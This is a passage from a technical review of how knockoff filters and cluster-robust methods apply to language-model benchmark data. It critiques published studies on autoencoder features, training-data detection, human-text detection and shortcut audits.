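Li and Fithian do not discuss clusters, but their theorem covers them if the number of prompts grows. For a linear regression, the standard cluster-robust covariance matrix, as described by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, is

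Λ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ × (Σ s_k s_kᵀ) × (XᵀX)⁻¹, with s_k = X_kᵀû_k,

where the sum runs over prompts, X_k contains the ten rows for prompt k, and û_k contains their residuals. The formula assumes that different prompts are independent but allows any pattern of correlation within a prompt. Logistic regressions have a similar formula, and a mixed model, which gives each prompt its own random shift, supplies its own covariance matrix.

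The tester can then run ordinary knockoff software on an artificial dataset with 120 rows. The top 60 rows of the predictor table are Λ̂^(−1/2) and the bottom 60 are zeros. The outcome column is Λ̂^(−1/2)β̂ followed by 60 standard normal draws. If β̂ is normal and Λ̂ is correct, this dataset follows a linear model with independent errors and the same true coefficients as the original regression.

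In this version, a null predictor is one whose true coefficient is zero. So temperature would be null in the earlier example where it helps on half of all prompts and hurts equally on the other half. The varying effect makes the estimated coefficient more variable, but the cluster-robust matrix allows for that.

### Transforming the data first

If the tester knows how the errors within a prompt are related, generalized least squares offers a simpler solution that keeps the exact guarantee. It multiplies the outcome and every predictor by the inverse square root of the error covariance matrix. The result is a standard regression with uncorrelated errors and unchanged coefficients, as *ℓ1-Regularized Generalized Least Squares* (Nobari and Gibberd, 2024) explains. The tester can then make fixed-X knockoffs from the transformed predictors.

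Suppose any two errors from the same prompt have correlation ρ. Up to a constant factor, the transformation subtracts a fraction

θ = 1 − √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

of each prompt's average from the outcome and from every predictor. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, θ is 0.70. This and the other calculations for the running example are not in the papers cited here.

Prompt length is constant within a prompt, so the transformation shrinks it to 30% of its original size. The transformation also halves the error variance. For prompt length, the 2,000 rows are therefore equivalent to 0.30² × 2,000/0.5, or about 364 independent rows, which matches the design effect. For a randomly drawn temperature, the 2,000 rows are equivalent to about 3,600 independent rows. The tester can put all 60 predictors into one test without knowing the error variance. If prompts have different numbers of samples, θ differs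 between prompts, so the tester must transform the constant column too.

The tester has to estimate ρ. If the estimate is 0.3 but the true value is 0.5, some correlation remains after the transformation. A null prompt length then gets a positive W score about 60% of the time if its knockoff ignores prompts, compared with 74% without the transformation.

Nobari and Gibberd studied how estimating the error covariance affects lasso regression when errors are correlated over time. They fitted a lasso, estimated the correlation from its residuals, used the estimate to transform the data, and fitted a second lasso. The second lasso estimated the coefficients more accurately than an ordinary lasso when the errors were strongly correlated, and about as accurately when they were independent. They did not test knockoffs or clustered errors.

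The transformation assumes that ρ is the same for every prompt. This is a strong assumption, because ρ may differ between prompts. If a model always gets the easy prompts right, its errors will vary less on them than on the harder ones. The cluster-robust matrix avoids this assumption, but the tester then has to estimate many more quantities.

### How many prompts the covariance matrix needs

A covariance matrix for 60 coefficients contains 1,830 separate variances and covariances. *Cluster-Robust Standard Errors for Linear Regression Models with Many Controls* (2018) notes that the standard estimator is consistent when the number of predictors is fixed and cluster sizes are bounded. This result gives little assurance when there are only 200 prompts for 60 predictors.

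To see how large the errors could be, suppose that the 60 estimated coefficients are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Any weighted combination whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has variance 1. Even if each prompt's contribution s_k were Gaussian, a covariance matrix estimated from 200 prompts would give some of these combinations a variance of about 0.2 and others about 2.4. The tester would add noise to cancel correlations that do not exist and leave some real ones in place.

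| Dataset | Clusters | Predictors | Estimated variances when the true value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 200 | 60 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Al-Haque and Johnson's software tasks, by repository | 1,553 | 54 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Running example with more prompts | 6,000 | 60 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

About 100 clusters per predictor would therefore keep these errors within roughly 20%. With fewer clusters than predictors, the matrix isn't invertible. This rules out the method for Motger and colleagues' 124 linguistic features if the 100 pairs of definitions are the clusters.

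The estimated variances also tend to be too small, because a regression fits its own data too closely. Pesaran and Xie (2026) show in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* that the relative bias is of order 1/G for G clusters, and propose a correction that reduces it to order 1/G². In the running example, the 40 prompt-level predictors and the constant absorb about a fifth of the variation between prompts. The usual small-sample correction raises the variances by only 4%, because it depends on the number of predictors relative to the 2,000 rows.

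This bias would make p-values too small, but it affects the signs less. If all the estimated variances and covariances are a fifth too small, the added noise is also too small, and ξ contains a slight clue to the signs of null coefficients. For word count and sentence count, a guess at the sign based on ξ alone would be right about 51.5% of the time.

For a yes-or-no feature that is constant within prompts, the bias depends on the size of the smaller group of prompts. If only four of the 200 prompts contain a negation, the other 196 do little to improve the estimated variance of the feature's coefficient. Pesaran and Xie warn that their corrected variance can even be negative when one group is this small. MacKinnon and colleagues report that if only one cluster has the feature, the usual standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

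MacKinnon and colleagues also reject the common rule that 50 clusters are enough. They find that inference about a single coefficient can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters but unreliable with 200 very different ones. In one simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half the data, tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis nearly half the time. This is a concern for software benchmarks if a few repositories supply most of the tasks. A jackknife estimate, made by refitting the regression without each cluster in turn, is usually more reliable.

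When many models answer the same prompts, the covariance matrix must account for clustering by both prompt and model. The usual estimate adds the two sources of dependence and subtracts their overlap. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the result can imply negative variances, in which case the matrix would need a further adjustment before whitening.

With 200 prompts, a mixed model or the generalized least squares transformation may be the better compromise. The tester then estimates one or two numbers to describe the dependence instead of 1,830, but may describe it wrongly.

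### What the noise costs

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, whitening can make the filter miss real effects. At q = 0.2, the filter needs at least five correct signs for each wrong one. Li and Fithian use this requirement to derive a rough minimum for a detectable effect. If whitening multiplies a coefficient's variance by d, its true effect should be at least √(d × ln(1/q)/2) standard errors. At q = 0.2, the minimum is about 1.2 standard errors for word count, where d = 1.8, and 2.8 when d = 10.

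Li and Fithian recommend checking these variances before running the filter and using another method if most of them are large. With independent errors, the analyst can check them before seeing any outcomes. The cluster-robust matrix depends on the residuals, but the analyst can still inspect it without looking at the coefficients.

Correlation between predictors is often less harmful than correlation between their estimated coefficients. Li and Fithian simulated 3,000 rows and 1,000 predictors, 30 of which affected the outcome, with a target rate of 20%. They compared a practical version of the filter with an ideal one that uses the true coefficients to rank the predictors and guess their signs:

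| Pairs with a correlation of 0.2 | Real predictors found, practical filter | Ideal filter | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 77% | 97% | 78% | 43% |
| Estimated coefficients | 0% | 3% | 76% | 42% |

Positively correlated text features resemble the first row, because their coefficients tend to be negatively correlated. The second row resembles a comparison of many treatments with one control.

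### Many prompt variants and one baseline

Suppose a tester compares 60 rewordings of a prompt with the original wording and collects the same number of answers for each. If the original does badly by chance, all 60 rewordings look better than they are. Their estimated effects therefore have correlations of 0.5 with one another, even if the answers are independent. Testing every wording on the same questions may cancel differences in question difficulty, but the chance error in the original's score remains.

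If each effect is measured in standard errors, each estimate has variance 1, and the sum of the 60 estimates has variance 60 + 60 × 59 × 0.5 = 1,830. Adding independent noise cannot reduce this variance. If the noisy estimates are uncorrelated and each has variance d, their sum has variance 60d, so d must be at least 30.5. An effect of 5 standard errors is then at most 5/√30.5, or 0.9, of the noisy estimate's standard errors, and the noisy estimate has the right sign at most 82% of the time. Bonferroni's correction at the 5% level would detect the same effect 95% of the time.

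The tester could add less noise to a few chosen rewordings. For five of them, d could be as low as 3, but the other 55 would then need so much noise that their signs would be useless.

The loss grows with the number of comparisons. Li and Fithian consider a million treatments that all have real effects of 5.25 standard errors, with correlations of 0.5 and a target rate of 5%. They show that no version of the fixed-X filter can select more than 387 treatments on average, and a simulation lowers this limit to 84. Bonferroni's correction would find roughly 400,000. Reducing the correlations to 0.05 raises the simulated limit to only 865.

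Zhang gives a similar example with 5,000 scores with correlations of 0.05. If the noise is symmetric across the scores, their variance must rise from 1 to 1 + 4,999 × 0.05 = 250.95, which shrinks an effect of 4.5 to 0.284. Zhang's repairs based on sign odds avoid this shrinkage because they keep the original scores and lower the filter's level instead.

The tester with 60 rewordings could collect twelve times as many answers to the original prompt, which adds only 18% to the total number of answers. The effect that had shrunk to 0.9 would then be 2.9 after whitening, and its sign would be right 99.8% of the time. The tester could also split the baseline answers into twelve batches and compare each batch with five rewordings, which gives the same 2.9.

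Luo and colleagues simulated drug trials with this second design, using a separate control group for every five drugs. The filter did well there at q = 0.2, partly because the lasso can detect an unlucky comparison. If four drugs look harmful and the fifth looks useless, the control group probably did well by chance, and the fifth drug may actually work. Luo and colleagues' calibrated version of the filter also helps when the design makes good knockoffs impossible.

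Another option is to compare each rewording with the average of all 61 wordings. The estimates then have correlations of only −1/60, so whitening has almost no downside. But this changes the question, because a rewording that performs exactly like the original can still differ from the average if many of the others help.

Removing a shared component does not always make the filter work. Li and Fithian tested whether the previous day's market return predicted the returns of 470 shares, after subtracting the overall market's movement from each share's return. They estimated the covariance matrix by resampling 1,259 trading days. At a target of 20%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 11 shares, while the filter selected none in 26 of 30 runs. This result was foreseeable from the covariance matrix, because whitening multiplied the variance by at least 6 for all but two of the shares.

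## How have knockoffs been used on language-model data?

A few published studies have used the knockoff filter on language-model data, though not to find what predicts benchmark results. One study treats texts as rows and tests features of a model's internal activity. Two others test the texts themselves, to decide which ones a model was trained on or which ones a person wrote. Clustering causes a different problem in each design. If texts are rows, related texts make the rows dependent, so the knockoffs must copy that dependence. If the texts themselves are tested, the signs of related texts' W scores can be correlated.

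### Features inside a model

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The model was Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each of the 4,096 rows was an extract from a film review in the SST-2 dataset, and the outcome was the extract's human label, positive or negative. Enkhbayar was therefore testing which features carry information about sentiment, not what makes the model succeed.

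Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features. This selection doesn't weaken the guarantee because it was made without using the labels. With Gaussian knockoffs, lasso logistic regression and q = 0.1, the filter selected 129 of the 512 features, about a quarter.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters carry no signal, but a real feature can also go unselected because the evidence for it is weak. Enkhbayar also treats the target as a guarantee that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, but the target limits only the average false proportion over repeated datasets. The selected features had scores averaging 5.4 times the typical size of the rejected ones, but this is not separate evidence that they are real, because the filter chose them for their large scores.

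The knockoffs are a bigger concern. The feature with the third-highest score was active in only 5% of rows, while a Gaussian knockoff is non-zero in practically every row. Fan and colleagues' large-sample result for Gaussian knockoffs does not cover this case, because a penalised logistic regression depends on more than means and covariances. Enkhbayar also estimated the covariance matrix's 131,328 separate entries from the same 4,096 rows.

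### What a strongly negative score means

Five features had scores between −0.297 and −0.445, so their knockoffs looked considerably more important than the features themselves. Enkhbayar calls such features "misleading" and suggests that they reflect spurious correlations with sentiment, which the filter correctly rejected.

The coin-flip argument gives a simpler explanation. A null feature is as likely to score −0.445 as +0.445, so a list of several hundred null features should include some large negative scores. Among the 383 rejected features, 203 had positive scores and 180 did not, which is close to the even split expected if nearly all of them are null.

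The filter uses the negative scores to estimate the number of false discoveries in the selected list, so they are more informative about the list than about the individual features that have them. The threshold was 0.158, and for the knockoff+ rule to select 129 features at q = 0.1, at most 11 scores can be at or below −0.158.

A real feature can also get a negative score if its knockoff is almost a duplicate, or if other columns contain much the same information, as with word count and sentence count. Enkhbayar used the same s for every feature, limited by the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. With 512 correlated features, that eigenvalue may be very small.

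Running the filter on new sentences would help to settle this. If the knockoffs are valid, a null feature's sign would be equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever it was in the first run. If a feature stayed strongly negative, that would suggest a problem with the knockoffs or correlation between real features, not that the feature is misleading.

### Fragments of the same sentence

Enkhbayar does not discuss dependence between rows, but SST-2's rows are clustered because many are phrases from the same sentence. Its Hugging Face description lists 11,855 sentences in the underlying corpus, which a parser divided into 215,154 phrases. Some rows are fragments such as "funny yet". The TensorFlow catalogue lists 67,349 training rows, and another Hugging Face page lists 6,920 sentence-level labels for the positive-or-negative task, which gives an average of nearly ten rows per sentence.

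Sampling only 4,096 rows breaks up most of these clusters. If the sample was random and every sentence supplied the same number of rows, each sampled row would share its sentence with about 0.5 others on average. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be about 1.3. A null feature that is constant within sentences would then have a positive score about 54% of the time, but a score of 3 standard deviations would still be three times as likely to be positive as negative. These figures are only a rough guide to this study because they use the earlier formulas for row-wise knockoffs and uncorrelated predictors. Long sentences have more phrases, so they would make the clustering somewhat worse.

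Using all 67,349 rows would raise the design effect to about 5.4, almost the same as in the running example. The larger sample would allow more precise covariance estimates, but it would also greatly increase the bias from ignoring how rows cluster by sentence.

### Paraphrases as knockoffs

When each hypothesis is about one text, the knockoff is another version of that text. *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used paraphrases as knockoffs to identify which texts a model had been trained on. The null hypothesis for each text is that it was not in the training data, and the model's parameters serve as the outcome.

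The importance measure is based on how much the model's parameters would change if it trained on the text. A text it has already seen should change them less. Hu and colleagues scored the original and ten paraphrases this way, then took the difference between the original's score and the paraphrases' average.

They fine-tuned three models on part of each of three datasets, then tried to identify those texts among others that the models had not seen. WikiMIA contains Wikipedia texts about events, and the other two datasets come from BBC news. These are the results for a target false discovery rate of 10%, with the share of training texts found in brackets:

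| Dataset | GPT-2 | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 19.7% (86.9%) | 23.0% (99.8%) | 19.3% (95.8%) |
| XSum | 23.8% (100%) | 10.9% (99.5%) | 10.1% (99.0%) |
| BBC Real Time | 10.1% (34.9%) | 7.1% (98.0%) | 6.7% (97.3%) |

Hu and colleagues say that the method controls the false discovery rate on XSum and BBC Real Time, but the highest rate in the table is for GPT-2 on XSum. They attribute the excess on WikiMIA to the paraphrases not being perfectly interchangeable with the originals. To test this, they chose a subset of the unseen texts whose scores were more evenly balanced around zero, and the rate was better controlled. This confirms that an imbalance was the problem, but not that the paraphrases caused it. A tester could not make this correction in practice, because it requires knowing which texts are unseen.

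The high power is probably due largely to the fine-tuning, which had just exposed each model to the training texts at least three times. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses p-values instead of knockoffs, reports far lower power on WikiMIA. In one comparison with a 20-billion-parameter model and a 10% target, its method found 1.65% of the training texts and a standard procedure found 0.46%.

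### Rewrites by another language model

In *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering*, Liu (2026) used a similar comparison to identify human writing. A language model, Gemma, rewrote each text. The rewrite of a machine-written text should statistically resemble the original, while rewriting a human text should shift it towards machine style.

The null hypothesis here is that a machine wrote the text, so the filter limits the share of machine-written texts among those it labels human. It does not limit how many human-written texts it fails to label human, so it would not protect students from false accusations if a teacher treated all those other essays as machine-written.

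For each of 19 domains, such as finance and sports, Liu had 200 human texts and 200 from each of four language models. These are the results for texts by GPT-3.5 Turbo at a target of 20%, averaged over domains:

| Score used to compare text and rewrite | Machine texts with a positive score | False discovery rate | Human texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D, a trained measure of distance | 31% | 17.3% | 83.3% |
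| ImBD, trained to prefer human texts | 47% | 21.6% | 68.2% |
| Likelihood, with no extra training | 50% | 20.2% | 22.0% |

The guarantee holds only if, for any two texts, the chance that the source model writes the first and Gemma turns it into the second equals the chance of the reverse. Liu says that no real rewriting model meets this condition exactly. Gemma has its own writing patterns, so its rewrites of GPT-3.5 texts will tend to differ from the originals in a consistent direction. When Liu also used a version of Gemma to score likelihood, the scores became badly skewed, and a smaller model worked better.

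### Zero average is not enough

Liu corrected the scores by subtracting the average score of machine-written texts from another domain. This can bring the average null score close to zero, but the filter needs positive and negative null scores to be equally common at every size. If L2D's null scores average zero and only 31% are positive, the positive ones must be more than twice as large as the negative ones on average. L2D still stayed below its target, but the symmetry condition cannot explain why.

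Averaging over paraphrases, as Hu and colleagues do, raises the same problem. Their proof that the averaged score is symmetric treats the signs of the differences as independent, even though every difference uses the original text's score. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unseen text and each of its paraphrases independently score 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With one paraphrase, the difference is equally likely to be +10 or −10. With the average of ten paraphrases, a difference of +5 or more is nearly 70 times as likely as one of −5 or less. Skew in the opposite direction would make the filter too cautious instead.

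Using a single paraphrase avoids this flaw but reduces power. On BBC Real Time with Mistral-7B, the method found 52% of the training texts with one paraphrase and 81% with ten. The observed false discovery rate was below the target in both cases, so the skew may have been harmless there.

### When the texts share a source

Both detection studies assume that null texts have independent scores. That assumption is doubtful for a hundred articles from one news agency or a hundred answers written from one prompt template. If the rewriting model changes the template's wording in a characteristic way, all hundred scores may shift in the same direction. The filter may then select most of these texts in one dataset and none in another, as in Zhang's examples of linked signs.

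Liu's correction can create such a link even between unrelated texts, because it subtracts the same estimated average from every score. If the null scores are normally distributed and the estimate is too low by 0.2 standard deviations, a null score of size 3 is 3.3 times as likely to be positive as negative. An estimate that is too high has the opposite effect, so errors in different domains can partly cancel in the average results.

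Clusters can also bias individual signs in training-data detection. Two articles about one event may quote the same statement, and a random split could put only one of them in the training data. The other would still look familiar because of the shared quotation, but its paraphrase might reword the quotation and look less familiar, so the unseen article would tend to get a positive score. This resembles the failure of row-wise knockoffs, because the paraphraser handles each text separately and does not preserve what it shares with other texts.

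How to correct for clustering depends on what the texts represent. In the autoencoder study, a valid knockoff of a feature must reproduce how the feature's values are related across fragments of the same sentence. In a detection study, an analyst could keep one text per source or compute a single score for each source. Scoring whole sources addresses a different question, such as whether a model was trained on a publisher's archive, but that may be what matters in a copyright dispute.

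### Groups of coefficients

Comparisons among language models motivated *Split Group Knockoffs*, a paper presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. Its method tests groups of quantities calculated from a statistical model's coefficients, such as the differences between coefficients. Twenty language models have 190 pairwise differences, but any 19 that link all the models determine the rest. An analyst therefore cannot treat the differences as 190 separate predictors and swap each one freely with a knockoff.

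The method extends *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021), which introduced split knockoffs for effects of interest that are combinations of coefficients. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) gives the example of a disease that depends on a biological pathway, which combines the effects of several genes. In an audit of language models, *Split Group Knockoffs* found that disagreement between models was concentrated in subjects that require more complex reasoning and understanding of meaning.

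In both *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) and the newer method, a "group" is a set of features or coefficients, not rows. Ten columns describing a prompt's topic could form such a group, but ten answers to the same prompt are a cluster of rows. Testing the topic columns together does not make those answers independent.

### The nearest test on benchmark items

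No published study appears to have used knockoffs to find predictors of results on benchmark items, prompts or repeated samples. The closest study, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026), tested whether yes-or-no properties of questions were associated with errors by Claude Haiku 4.5. It compared each property with decoys made by shuffling yes-or-no labels across questions, then checked the selected properties on held-out questions.

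The procedure confirmed six properties in a set of 160 artificial questions about looking up codes in tables. It confirmed none in 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, or in 115 from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. These two results are only weak evidence that there was nothing to find, because in simulations of the two benchmarks the procedure confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time.

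Repantis and colleagues borrow the idea of a negative control from knockoffs but do not claim the knockoff guarantee. Their threshold omits the plus one, so the estimated share of false discoveries can be zero just because no decoy scored highly. When they shuffled the errors on LongBench v2 so that every association was false, the first stage selected something in 23% of runs, compared with a nominal 10%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the rate to about 10%.

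Shuffled decoys also differ from knockoffs because they test each property without holding the others fixed. One confirmed property was the combination of a long chain of lookups and a flattened table format. Questions with this combination had an error rate of 57.5%, against 29.2% for all other questions. But the published rates imply an error rate of 72.5% for long chains without the flattened format, so the combination stood out because long chains are hard, and flattening did not make them harder.

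When rows are clustered, decoys shuffled row by row would have the same flaw as row-wise knockoffs. Repantis and colleagues say their simulations do not establish error control for clustered observations.

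## Does a selected predictor show a cause, a shortcut or a confounder?

Selection alone does not show whether a predictor is a cause, a shortcut or a confounder. A valid filter limits the share of accidental associations among the predictors it selects, but a shortcut that really predicts the score is a correct selection. The invented examples below and the calculations based on them are not from the papers cited here.

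### Answer length and a model judge

Suppose a second language model judges the answers and passes 50% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones. The judge may be biased toward long answers. Half of all answers may be correct whatever their length, while the judge passes 90% of correct answers, 10% of short wrong answers and 40% of long wrong ones. Alternatively, the long answers may be better. If 50% of short answers and 69% of long ones are correct, a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, whatever their length, produces the same pass rates.

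Length is a real predictor of the judge's marks in both cases, so the filter should select it. The tester could separate the two explanations by using human grades as the outcome instead. If the judge is biased, length would then become null. The tester could also pad some answers with harmless text and have the judge mark them again.

Judges may not always prefer long answers. *HoWToBench* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 between length and the judge's score on one type of writing task. Here too, the judge may have been responding to length itself, or the longer texts may have been worse.

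### Template wording and difficulty

Suppose the prompts come from templates, and the model succeeds on 40% of prompts that contain the phrase "in total" and 70% of the others. Template authors tend to use the phrase in problems that need several calculations, but the table does not record the number of calculations. As with the technical term in the earlier example, better knockoffs cannot remove an association that comes from the authors' habits.

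*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* describes when a non-null predictor is a cause. Either the table must contain every cause of the outcome, or the missing causes must be unrelated to the predictor once the other columns are known. The phrase meets neither condition, but a randomly assigned feature meets the second.

The tester could write every problem with and without the phrase. If the long problems stay at 40% when the phrase is removed and the short ones stay at 70% when it is added, the phrase is only a proxy for difficulty.

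### Response length, between the prompt and the result

The same paper assumes that the predictors help determine the outcome and not the reverse. This assumption is reasonable for DNA, which exists before any disease, and for the wording of a prompt. It is less clearly reasonable for response length, because the model produces the response while it solves the problem.

Including response length as a predictor can hide a cause. Suppose an instruction to show every step makes answers longer, and the extra steps make them more accurate. If length captures all of this effect, the instruction adds no information about accuracy once length is included, so it is null by definition even though it raises accuracy.

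Response length can also make a harmless instruction look harmful. Suppose the tester tells the model to be brief on a random half of the prompts, and this has no effect on success. Half of the prompts are hard, but the table does not record which:

| Prompt | Told to be brief | Answer length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Short | 90% |
| Easy | No | Medium | 90% |
| Hard | Yes | Medium | 30% |
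| Hard | No | Long | 30% |

The success rate is 60% with or without the instruction, but among medium-length answers it is 30% with the instruction and 90% without it. The instruction is therefore not null in a table that includes length. Rerunning the random number generator would not produce a valid knockoff of the instruction, because the new draw would lack the real instruction's relationship to answer length. To measure the effect of a prompt or setting, a tester should leave out columns that the model's response determines.

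*FDR Controlled Multiple Testing for Union Null Hypotheses* (Dai and Zheng, 2022) suggests a way to search for variables that lie on the path from a treatment to an outcome. Such a variable must be associated with the treatment, and with the outcome when the treatment is held fixed. Answer length passes both tests in the table above, yet it has no effect on success. Unrecorded difficulty causes its association with success when the treatment is held fixed.

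### Why a real predictor may be missing

The filter may leave out a relevant predictor because the evidence for it is too weak or because there are too few real predictors to reach the minimum list size.

Near-duplicate predictors can also make each other hard to detect. If word count and character count have a correlation of 0.98, character count explains all but 4% of the variance in word count. Showing that word count matters separately would then take about 25 times as many prompts as it would if the two were uncorrelated.

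The tester can also test the two columns as a group instead of dropping one. *Controlling FDR in selecting group-level simultaneous signals from multiple data sources* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) groups columns by medical concept, such as obesity, which one hospital may record as a body mass index and another as a category. With groups, the joint distribution of the columns and their knockoffs only has to stay the same when a whole group is swapped with its knockoffs. This looser condition lets each knockoff differ more from its original, which can raise power. Selecting a group of length measures would show that prompt length matters, but not which measure of it.

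### Requiring the association in several environments

A selected predictor may matter for only some of the prompts. *Searching for local associations while controlling the false discovery rate* (Gablenz, Sesia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a variable that affects the outcome in half of a population. The ordinary filter can select the variable but cannot identify which half it affects. The paper's version searches for subgroups in which each predictor matters and tests them while controlling the false discovery rate.

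The multi-environment knockoff filter instead selects predictors whose association with the outcome holds in every environment. An environment can be a population, a hospital or, in an evaluation, a family of prompts. The null hypothesis is that a predictor carries no information about the outcome in at least one environment, once the other predictors are known. Rejecting it means that the predictor carries such information in every environment.

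The analyst computes a W score for each predictor in each environment. A predictor's combined score is positive only if all its W scores are positive, and its size is the product of their sizes. The analyst then applies the knockoff+ threshold to the combined scores. If the predictor is null in even one environment, its sign there is a fair coin toss, so the combined score is positive at most half the time.

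Running the ordinary filter in each environment and keeping the predictors on every list does not give the same guarantee. Suppose two prompt families each produce a list of 20 predictors, four of which are false discoveries (20%). Four predictors matter in both families and appear on both lists. Each family's four false discoveries are real predictors in the other family and also appear on that family's list. The lists then share 12 predictors, eight of which matter in only one family. Pooling the families doesn't help, because a pooled test can also select a predictor that matters in only one.

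Requiring consistency across environments makes a causal reading easier to defend, because the missing causes need only be unrelated to the predictor in at least one environment, instead of in the whole dataset. If one prompt family uses "in total" equally often in long and short problems, the phrase should fail the test there. But if the same biased judge marks every family, answer length will predict the marks in all of them. The environments must therefore differ in whatever the tester suspects, such as the judge.

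Requiring an association in every environment can severely reduce power. If the tester divides 200 prompts equally among four families, an effect of 3 standard errors in the full data is typically only 1.5 in each family. A predictor with an 80% chance of a positive score in each family has only a 41% chance of a positive score in all four. The paper's analysis of height in the UK Biobank shows a similar loss. With the genome divided into its widest segments, a pooled analysis found 3,073 associations. Only 68 held in at least two of five populations, three in at least four, and none in all five, partly because 90% of the participants belonged to one population. As a compromise, the paper also gives a test that requires an association in most environments.

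Consistency across families also does not fix the problem with row-wise knockoffs. In the running example, a null prompt length with a score of 3 standard deviations had 106 to 1 odds of being positive. If its score were that large in four families, all four scores would be positive about 96% of the time.

### Models as environments

Using models as environments is riskier if they answer the same prompts. Dai and Zheng's method assumes independent experiments, and one of its standard scores multiplies the signed W scores from each experiment, so two negative scores make a positive one. If the same prompts are hard for both models, a null predictor's chance association with difficulty tends to give its two W scores the same sign. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts and the tester uses one set of knockoffs for both, the product is positive about 67% of the time for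 a prompt-level predictor that is null for both models.

Requiring both scores to be positive avoids this bias, but the published guarantee still assumes that the environments' data are independent. Giving each model different prompts from unrelated sources would satisfy the assumption but leave fewer prompts per model.

Dai and Zheng's example shows the lack of power. They divided 1,994 American communities into two groups by racial composition and looked for predictors of crime among 95 features. At a target of 10%, they selected three features using the lenient threshold, which omits the plus one. The knockoff+ threshold would have selected none, because at that target it can't select fewer than ten features.

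### Changing the feature and running the model again

A more direct test is to change the feature and see whether the result changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined this with a statistical screen. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training them to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure had four stages:

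1. GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any pair of sentences.
2. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava tested each for association with the labels, corrected for multiple testing and repeated the test on held-out examples. They kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.
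3. GPT-4o edited sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another model checked the label.
4. They measured how far the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. A pattern counted as exploited if the average fall exceeded 3 percentage points, with p below 0.01.

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Removing words that the two sentences shared lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points. In film reviews, BERT exploited none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. These were mostly words of praise or criticism, which predict the label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. BERT could still detect that opinion when the edited review expressed it differently.

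The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association does not guarantee exploitation. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it because the test had only 27 original texts, which gave it a power of only 34%. The pattern's average fall was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation, which passed with 421 original texts. GPT-4o produced 55 usable edits from the 27 texts, and Ravuru and Srivastava rightly counted the texts, not the edits.

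### What an edit can test

An edit can change more than its target. In a human audit, 94 of 100 edited texts kept their correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava also removed patterns together when they occurred together, so the measured fall may overstate the effect of any single pattern. Removing a feature may be harder than adding one. When *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate simple rewrites out of 10, the average was 9.38 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one. A more guided method raised the average for removal to 9.32.

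Adding a third version of a text can sometimes separate the effects of two features. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests whether search systems favour machine-written passages. The machine-written versions in its dataset were generally shorter than the human originals, so a preference for them could have been a preference for short passages. The study therefore added longer machine-written versions with the same meaning.

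Some features cannot change without changing the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary ones, such as the word "not". Replacing the name should not change the prediction, but removing "not" often changes the correct answer, so a changed prediction in that case is not evidence of a shortcut. To test whether a model relies too heavily on "not", a tester must keep the word and change the text around it, which introduces other differences. These can matter a lot. In the paper, RoBERTa-large's accuracy was 56.2% on one set of sentence pairs and 93.6% on another, although in both sets the two sentences share many words and the second does not follow from the first.

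### Auditing a benchmark for shortcuts

Testers can also look for shortcuts in the questions themselves. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks by giving three language models the answer options without the question. The models chose an answer and then guessed the original question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the majority answer was right but the guessed question did not match the real one.

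On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. In most of the other cases, the models had worked out the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues consider this less of a problem than a shortcut, although a benchmark meant to test reading would still be measuring something else. The highest shortcut rate was 23%, on SocialIQA, which tests social common sense.

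These rates depend on a model's judgement of whether two questions match. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation sample, while labelling every item sound would have agreed on 64%, so a rate as low as 6% is uncertain.

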